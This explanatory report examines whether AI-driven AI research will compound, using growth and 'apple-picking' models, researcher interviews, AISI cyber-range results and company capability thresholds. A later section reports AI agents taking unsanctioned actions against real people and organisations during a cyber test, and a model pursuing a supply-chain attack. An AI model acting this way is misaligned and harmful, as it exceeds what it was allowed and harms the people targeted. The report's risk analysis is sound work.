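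The second version is closer to how laboratories describe their work, since results on small models often don't hold for large ones, but its data are worse. Whitfill and Wu had one report of OpenAI's ratio of research compute to training compute, one to three in 2024, and applied it to every company in every year. That assumption determines the number of full-sized experiments, and they warn that the second estimate "could be badly wrong" if the ratio has changed. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate, that experiments took 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs only 10 per cent.

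The first estimate also depends on how the price of compute is calculated. When Whitfill and Wu changed their method, the estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which is statistically indistinguishable from 1. They describe the result as qualitatively similar, but an elasticity of 0.89 would put a ceiling on research output.

Even if full-sized experiments are essential, researchers can get round the limit if they can reliably predict a large model's behaviour from small tests. If each test is a thousandth of the size, they can run 1,000 for the compute of one full-sized test. Whitfill and Wu treat this predictive skill as fixed, so it doesn't affect their conditions for an explosion. But it is a research skill like any other, and AI may become better at it than people are.

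### The strength of the whole loop

Estimates of *r* and σ describe a future in which AI does the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the feedback that exists now, with people still involved, is strong enough to keep accelerating on its own. They multiply three links together:

- the return to research, which is *r*;
- the increase in research effort from a more capable AI;
- the increase in AI capability from more efficient software.

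If the product is above 1, progress speeds up even when staff and compute stay the same. METR's finding about Anthropic is not enough to answer the question, because the company's staff and compute were also growing.

They take *r* to be 1, because efficiency and research input both roughly tripled each year. At that value, research effort has to double each time efficiency doubles to keep efficiency growing at the same pace. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where past models gained about 4.5 points for every doubling of training compute, and assume that doubling efficiency adds as many points. Each 4.5-point gain therefore has to double research effort, which means raising it by roughly 15 per cent per point.

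Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 per cent more productive. To estimate the actual effect, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points less. They assume that AI gave little or no help when Sonnet came out, and take the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff later reported as an upper estimate. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 per cent per point, well short of the required 15 per cent.

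The conclusion depends on two rough numbers, the 9 per cent figure and the threshold. The staff's estimate was probably too high, and it covered only their own labour, which is just part of research. But 9 per cent is an average over a period in which AI went from being of doubtful use to writing most of the code, so the latest points were probably worth more than the early ones. The threshold could also be lower. The highest estimate in the table above is that efficiency improves tenfold a year. If that is right, *r* is about 2.1, the threshold falls to around 7 per cent, and the loop is already self-sustaining.

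A loop that passes the threshold may later fall below it. If AI can reduce only one of two equal parts of the cost of training, then by Amdahl's law the total can fall by at most half. Progress then stops until someone reduces the other part. Some methods are close to a natural limit. For example, a program that uses a chip at 50 per cent of its capacity can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves whatever it is good at and then stalls.

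They also distinguish narrow abilities from broad ones. The loop needs only the abilities that improve AI software, so AI could improve quickly at optimising algorithms but slowly at medicine or management. They think narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term, though a narrow system might discover a general learning method that extends the gains to other fields.

Economic feedback loops could add to the software loop. More capable AI earns more money, which pays for more chips, experiments and data. These loops are slower, but their strengths add to that of the software loop, so the combination could be self-sustaining even if no single loop is. Progress could also stall if companies ran out of electricity or investors' money before the loops were strong enough to sustain it.

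Better methods may depend on those chips too. The table of estimates shows larger gains for large models than for small ones, so many new methods might no longer help a company that stopped adding compute. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this pattern may reflect how companies have worked. Researchers had little reason to look for methods that suit small training runs because their compute kept growing. An AI told to improve itself on fixed chips would have good reason to look for such methods.

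In their METR note on the paper, Cunningham and Whitfill say the most uncertain link is how capability affects the speed of algorithmic progress. They list many possible bottlenecks but don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, and they say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Low-hanging fruit

Adding AI researchers may also be quite unlike adding people. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. People can reach all of them, slowly. AI agents pick much faster but reach only the lower branches. If *h* is the share of apples within the agents' reach, the share left on the tree is

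*h*e^(−*p*−*a*) + (1−*h*)e^(−*p*)

where *p* and *a* measure how much searching people and agents have done. The agents' work appears only in the first term, so however long they search, they leave the top of the tree untouched.

Suppose there are 100 apples and agents can reach 40 of them. Each $1,000 of agent time picks half of the reachable apples that remain, while each $1,000 of human time picks a tenth of all the apples that remain. After $1,000, the agents have 20 apples and the people have 10. After $5,000, the agents have almost 39 and the people have 41, and from then on the people pull further ahead.

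A sensible company would spend on agents first and switch to people once the easy improvements ran out. Progress would jump when each new AI model arrived and then return to its old percentage rate. In the growth model, by contrast, a more capable AI raises the rate itself. The difference arises because the growth model represents past progress with a single number, the level of efficiency. It therefore treats a case where all the easy improvements have been found the same as one where an equal number have been found evenly across easy and hard ones.

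Much of the evidence comes from a public contest to train a copy of GPT-2 as quickly as possible. Between May 2024 and spring 2026, contestants set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes. People devised a new training method, Muon, which cut the time by 21 per cent in one step and which developers of much larger models have since adopted. Two typical contributions from AI cut the time by about 1.2 and 0.9 per cent, one by replacing slow code with a faster library and the other by merging two operations. In a similar project by Andrej Karpathy, an agent tried about 700 changes in two days and kept about 20, which together cut the training time by 11 per cent. Karpathy said the changes were real improvements that he had missed, but not groundbreaking research.

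METR later measured how larger budgets affect agents' progress in the contest. People's improvements cost roughly $2,500 for each 1 per cent gain in speed. The agents found their first gains more cheaply, but according to Cunningham and colleagues, their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. The same pattern would explain why the first change in ELITE's self-editing experiment brought most of the benefit.

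These results describe the models of early and mid-2026, and the apple-picking model predicts that better AI models will reach higher branches. It allows for recursive self-improvement if picking apples makes the next generation of agents taller. The loop keeps going as long as there are enough apples just above the agents' reach. It would stall at a bare stretch of the tree, even if there were plenty of apples higher up, until people picked enough to get the agents past it. Cunningham and Shetty call their version of this loop a proof of concept, and nobody knows how the improvements in AI are spread over the tree.

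The model also leaves out two ways people and agents help each other. A human discovery often creates new easy improvements, such as tuning the settings of a new training method. Agents also make human researchers faster, which would raise the rate of progress as well as the level.

### What AI researchers disagree about

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers at AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Seventeen described a path on which AI first helps with code and then gradually becomes able to do research on its own. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement.

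The 25 interviewees disagreed about what would happen after automation. In Field (2026), *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, the lead interviewer writes that everyone accepts the "self-improvement" and the dispute is only about whether it would be "recursive". At some point in their interviews, 16 of the 25 expressed doubt that the feedback would compound. Of the 21 who gave a clear view on how AI would come to match human researchers, 12 expected existing scaling trends to be enough, and the other nine saw large obstacles.

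The researchers' doubts match the terms of the models fairly well. Eleven mentioned limits on compute, though some thought engineers could overcome them, and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder for AI. Cunningham and Shetty similarly treat deep ideas as beyond the agents' reach. Two researchers instead said that AI can already produce plenty of ideas, and that the hard part is recognising the good ones. One participant from an AI company described a "bootstrapping level", at which a model can judge and rank its own answers well enough that research no longer has to wait for people.

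Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automation, while academics more often thought it would require a conceptual breakthrough. Some company researchers attributed this to having watched models repeatedly beat predictions. But people who believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join those companies, and the companies have a reason to impress investors. One participant said that anyone at a university who raises the subject risks looking like a crackpot.

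The sample cannot show how common each view is. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and found many of the participants through personal contacts or earlier work on self-improvement. The interviews also took place before the rapid progress of 2026. In a separate METR study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8 per cent.

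### How to tell compounding from fizzling

The most direct test would be to hold the number of chips and human staff fixed, let AI do the research, and time each doubling of efficiency. If β is 1 and *r* is 1.2, the sixth doubling would take half as long as the first. If *r* is 0.7 instead, it would take 2.8 times as long. The second doubling would differ much less from the first, taking 13 per cent less time if *r* is 1.2 and 23 per cent more if *r* is 0.7. Researchers would need to time several doublings, because a single lucky discovery could hide either difference.

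Leading companies are unlikely to stop buying chips for the sake of an experiment, but one could set aside a fixed share of its chips. A smaller test could compare one generation of AI with the next. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) defines a system's "recursive gain" as positive if the system helps build a successor that needs less work for the next improvement of similar size, or that gets a bigger improvement from the same resources and information. It counts self-improvement as recursive only if such gains continue along a whole sequence of systems. Results from large models would be more convincing than results from small ones, for the same reason that full-sized experiments matter so much to the compute limit.

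A company could measure that limit by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labour to make this cheaper, or instead asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Testing only one increase in labour would reveal little, because noisy data could easily hide the difference between values of σ. In the earlier example with equal weights, ten times as much labour multiplies output by 1.8 when σ is 0.5 and by 3.2 when σ is 1. Another tenfold increase would add only 9 per cent when σ is 0.5, but would multiply output by 3.2 again when σ is 1.

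Testing the apple-picking model would require a different comparison, between successive generations of agents. Researchers could let one generation work on a training program until it could find no more improvements, then give the result to the next generation and measure how much further it got. If each generation added more than the last, without new human ideas in between, the gains would be compounding. If each added less, improvements would be getting harder to find faster than the agents were getting better at finding them.

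Companies could also check the 15 per cent threshold by giving similar teams models that are ten index points apart. The team with the better model would have to do about four times as much research for the loop to sustain itself at an *r* of 1. Companies would have to repeat the trial with each new generation of models, because the value of a point rises as AI takes over more of the work and falls when a bottleneck appears.

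## Which comes first: dangerous abilities or a closed loop?

By December 2026, AI models could break into a well-secured simulated company network without human help, but no AI system had built its own successor without people. This order is consistent with AI becoming dangerous before it can run the whole cycle of its own improvement. It is less clear how dangerous these abilities are, and how much the partial feedback that had already begun contributed to them.

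### The record for 2026

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simulated company networks called cyber ranges. In April 2026, it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a range called The Last Ones, which simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network. AISI estimates that the attack would take human experts about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, and *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the model as a step up over earlier ones. According to the technology site The Decoder, Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview's performance was still improving when it reached AISI's limit on how much text it could process, so the test may have understated its ability.

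OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to complete one of AISI's ranges. In May, a newer version of Mythos Preview also completed Cooling Tower, a range no model had solved before, as Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. On 1 December, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had solved it.

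| Results published | Model | Range | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | Newer Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Newer Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

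Each version of Mythos Preview had only ten attempts at The Last Ones, so the difference between them could easily be chance. The jump from GPT-5.6 Sol to the Astra models is far too large to be chance. GPT-6 Astra has 11 runs because an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of compute.

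In August, after running its own tests, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities, the highest level in its safety policy, for an unreleased model called Astra. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower. The Indian news outlet Mathrubhumi reports that OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Astra on 3 September as the first model rated "Critical", and that the company had delayed public access because of the rating. GPT-6.2 Astra later received the same rating.

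Other tests suggest a less dramatic jump. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a security company's tests on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39 per cent of the hard challenges, compared with 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite". A model that improves steadily can go from always failing a particular test to always passing it within one generation, so the change from no successes to complete success on Zero Energy partly reflects how difficult that range happened to be.

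Over the same period, AI did a growing share of the work of building new models, but not all of it. On 30 November, Dario Amodei wrote that AI could not yet autonomously build a successor that then builds its own, though it might be able to in the near future (quoted in Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). A company could conceal such a system, but METR examined Anthropic's internal data until late October, including scores for unreleased models, and mostly found AI helping people do research. No outsider has published a comparable study of OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

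### How dangerous are these abilities?

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes important limits to AISI's result. The network was a simulation with no security team watching it. AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The test therefore doesn't show that someone using the public version could break into a real company.

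Safeguards help only while the developer controls the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model and retrain it to remove its restrictions. In July, AISI reported that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months before them. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. If the shorter gap also applies to GPT-6 Astra, an open-weight model of similar ability would appear between January and April 2027, counting from September. Defenders will have such models too, and OpenAI hopes defenders will find weaknesses before attackers do.

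Even a model that could break into any company would lack most of what it needs to overpower humanity. It would still depend on people to run power stations and make chips, and it might be poor at long-term planning or at hiding its activities. Sotala argues that one strong ability could be enough, but his argument requires that ability to do enormous damage despite existing defences. His lower threshold is a catastrophe that kills at least ten million people, and breaking into a company network falls far short of that. The record therefore supports a fairly modest version of the claim about intermediate capability, which is that AI has developed, without a closed loop, abilities that would be very harmful in the wrong hands. Nobody has shown that it could cause a global catastrophe.

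The best outside judgement of that larger danger is fairly reassuring. Anthropic's August risk report raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models pursuing aims their developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), agreed as a best guess that the risk was low as of July in their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

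Their main reason was that the models' capabilities were limited, not that Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training worked well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their conclusion counts against the claim that AI was already catastrophically dangerous. But if limited ability is what keeps the risk low, any route to greater ability could raise it, including larger training runs, so their reasoning fits the view that danger doesn't require a closed loop. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) itself lists as a limitation that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger.

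The review was also fairly lightweight. Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report and had less access than the researchers in METR's later study of research speed. Anthropic could have blocked publication, though it removed nothing. The review does not cover OpenAI's models or misuse by people, only misaligned AI. On misuse, Anthropic disclosed in August that a gap in its classifiers, the automatic filters meant to catch dangerous requests, had gone unnoticed for 11 months. It therefore raised its estimate of the past risk that its models would help someone make known chemical or biological weapons.

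Some models have also used these abilities without permission. AISI disclosed in 2026 that AI agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations" during a routine cyber test. In October, it examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software or services they rely on. AISI also found that GPT-6 Astra behaved similarly in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models. None of these events was close to catastrophic, so they are compatible with METR's judgement. But they weaken the hope that models would gain dangerous abilities well before they showed any tendency to use them against people's wishes.

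### Did feedback help to produce them?

AI was already speeding up AI research when developers built these models, so the record doesn't clearly show what ordinary methods would have achieved alone. METR attributed perhaps 80 per cent of Anthropic's current acceleration to AI. If AI contributed similarly at OpenAI, partial feedback helped produce the Astra models, and their cyber abilities are also evidence for the research-automation view.

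To estimate roughly how much this might matter, suppose AI's help had made progress 1.7 times as fast ever since October 2025, when Anthropic's acceleration began. OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Astra 11 months later. Without AI's help, the same progress would have taken almost 19 months, so an equally capable model would have appeared around May 2027. The real delay would probably have been shorter because, as Lorica notes, AI's share of the acceleration was probably smaller in late 2025.

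On these figures, feedback brought the dangerous abilities forward by some months, but they would have come without it. The dependence would be stronger if the abilities had required a method that people could not have found without AI, but nobody has publicly identified such a method behind these results. In AISI's longer record of narrower cyber tests, the length of the tasks that models could complete unaided had been doubling every few months, and by May 2026 it was doubling faster. One would also expect this pattern if ordinary methods came first and feedback was then added to them.

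The claim that dangerous abilities arrive before AI can improve itself without people has already proved true for cyber attacks. The claim that they would arrive even if AI didn't help develop AI is harder to test, because every leading developer now uses AI in its work. A company that banned its researchers from using AI would provide a comparison, but it would quickly fall behind.

A closed loop could also follow soon after a dangerous ability, because both depend on some of the same skills. In August, OpenAI reported large gains in both agentic coding and cybersecurity. An agent that can work through an unfamiliar network for hours, test ideas and recover from mistakes has much of what it needs to run experiments on a new model. Cotra warns that if the current acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Dangerous abilities would then still come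 first, but by so little that governments and companies would have to deal with both problems at once.

### How companies write their thresholds

The leading AI companies have policies that set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they have said they will add safeguards or stop. These policies set separate thresholds for AI research, cyber attacks and biological weapons, so a company's models can cross one long before the others.

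Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023. Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework, whose thresholds it calls critical capability levels. The table paraphrases the main conditions. Google DeepMind's come from the September 2025 version, and OpenAI's conditions on AI research and biology come from the April 2025 version.

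| Company | AI research | Cyber attacks | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, plausibly because of AI | No separate threshold | One threshold for known weapons and another for novel ones |
| OpenAI, "Critical" level | AI research is fully automated, as shown by a superhuman AI researcher or by a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Without people, the model finds and exploits unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems", or devises and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets | The model helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes one without people |
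| Google DeepMind | AI has substantially accelerated progress; at a further level, it can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | The model helps enough with major attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | The model gives people with low or medium resources enough help to add expected harm on a severe scale |

OpenAI's cyber threshold concerns what a model can do, so the company can test for it before release, but Google DeepMind's concerns expected harm, which also depends on other people's defences. If hospitals and power companies improved their security between the releases of two identical models, the first could meet Google DeepMind's threshold and the second might not.

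The thresholds for AI research differ even more. OpenAI's "Critical" level describes something close to a closed loop, though OpenAI also has a lower level for a model that helps each researcher as much as a good engineer would. A company can cross Anthropic's threshold while people still do much of the work. In its May review of Anthropic's previous risk report, METR objected that the company's argument missed the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation, which could also be dangerous. Anthropic has since updated its threshold for automated research. A company whose rate of progress had doubled would now reach Anthropic's threshold but still be far from the fivefold speedup in OpenAI's Critical level.

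Companies usually continue their work after crossing a threshold. OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks after announcing that it could not rule out "Critical" ability. In between, it tightened its security controls, paused internal work that did not yet meet them, and automatically monitored every use of the model as an agent, including during training. The threshold therefore determined which precautions OpenAI took, and the model's safety depended on how well those precautions worked.

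A model's biological ability is harder to establish than its cyber ability. AISI can let a model attack a simulated network without hurting anyone, but an equivalent test in biology would involve making something dangerous. Evaluators must rely on indirect evidence, such as how well a model answers specialist questions or plans laboratory work. With only this evidence, developers might get less warning that a model can help make biological weapons than that it can hack. OpenAI said in June 2025 that its models were approaching its "High" threshold for biology, the level below "Critical".

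### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold for AI research, which it calls "dramatic acceleration", is disputed. In early November 2026, in the filing for its initial public offering, the company said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra concluded from METR's report and the text of the policy that Anthropic had already crossed it. METR was more cautious, finding it plausible that the July models had crossed an early-warning threshold but agreeing with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

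According to Cotra's summary of the policy, Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects overall progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. The speedup must also plausibly come from AI automating the research, rather than from faster growth in compute or other inputs.

This wording makes the threshold easier to cross. The company only has to expect a doubling, so it doesn't have to wait for test scores to show one. The link to AI only has to be plausible, and METR's estimate of 80 per cent goes well beyond that.

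The policy's threshold is harder to meet because its baseline is Anthropic's fastest sustained pace, whereas METR compared the company's recent pace with its average from March 2024 to October 2025. Brinsa notes that Anthropic may have gone through a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which would exaggerate the later increase. If the company's best sustained pace was 10 per cent above that average, METR's main estimate of 1.9 times the baseline falls to about 1.7. The increase would also fall short of the threshold if the true figure were near 1.3, the low end of METR's range.

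Tadepalli's argument about experiments matters for the second condition because, if extra research compute explains more than half of the acceleration, Anthropic could attribute it to another input rather than automation. The policy doesn't make clear whether compute bought for AI-assisted researchers counts as a separate input, and the redactions in METR's report keep outsiders from checking.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research "but it's hard to say exactly how much". He is probably right, and that makes it hard to apply a threshold that depends on measuring a twofold speedup. A company whose estimate runs from 1.3 to 3 can defend either answer about whether it has crossed the threshold for months, while the models it is trying to assess help to build the next ones. Cotra's reading seems slightly more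 natural than Anthropic's, given how little the policy requires, but the choice of baseline leaves room for doubt.

### The six-week delay

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's 30 November announcement that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The main purpose was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay, and he called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

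The AI Futures Project modelled the effect and got a much smaller number. Lifland reports that starting the training run six weeks late delays the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime, so the run starts with whatever better methods the researchers and their agents have found by then.

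Amodei also announced an experiment that acts on the feedback more directly. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that after training a model that "advances the frontier", Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei proposed that the law require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. The table gives Lifland's median estimates of how long each wait would delay two milestones. The estimates assume that developers keep to the 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress, and that the longer wait starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model.

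| Waiting period | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months later | About 3.5–5 months later |

These estimates come from the group's forecasting model and are highly uncertain, but they suggest that delaying the use of a new model in research slows the loop more than delaying one training run does.

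Lifland considers even the longer wait far too short. He thinks making the risk very small requires many years of slower development. That is longer than the US lead over China, so slowing down for that long would probably take an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate one. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

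The estimate of two to three days also leaves out better protection for the weights, the benefit that Amodei put first. That benefit doesn't depend on whether AI ever closes the loop, because anyone who stole the weights of a model like GPT-6.2 Astra could run it with its safeguards off, as AISI did.
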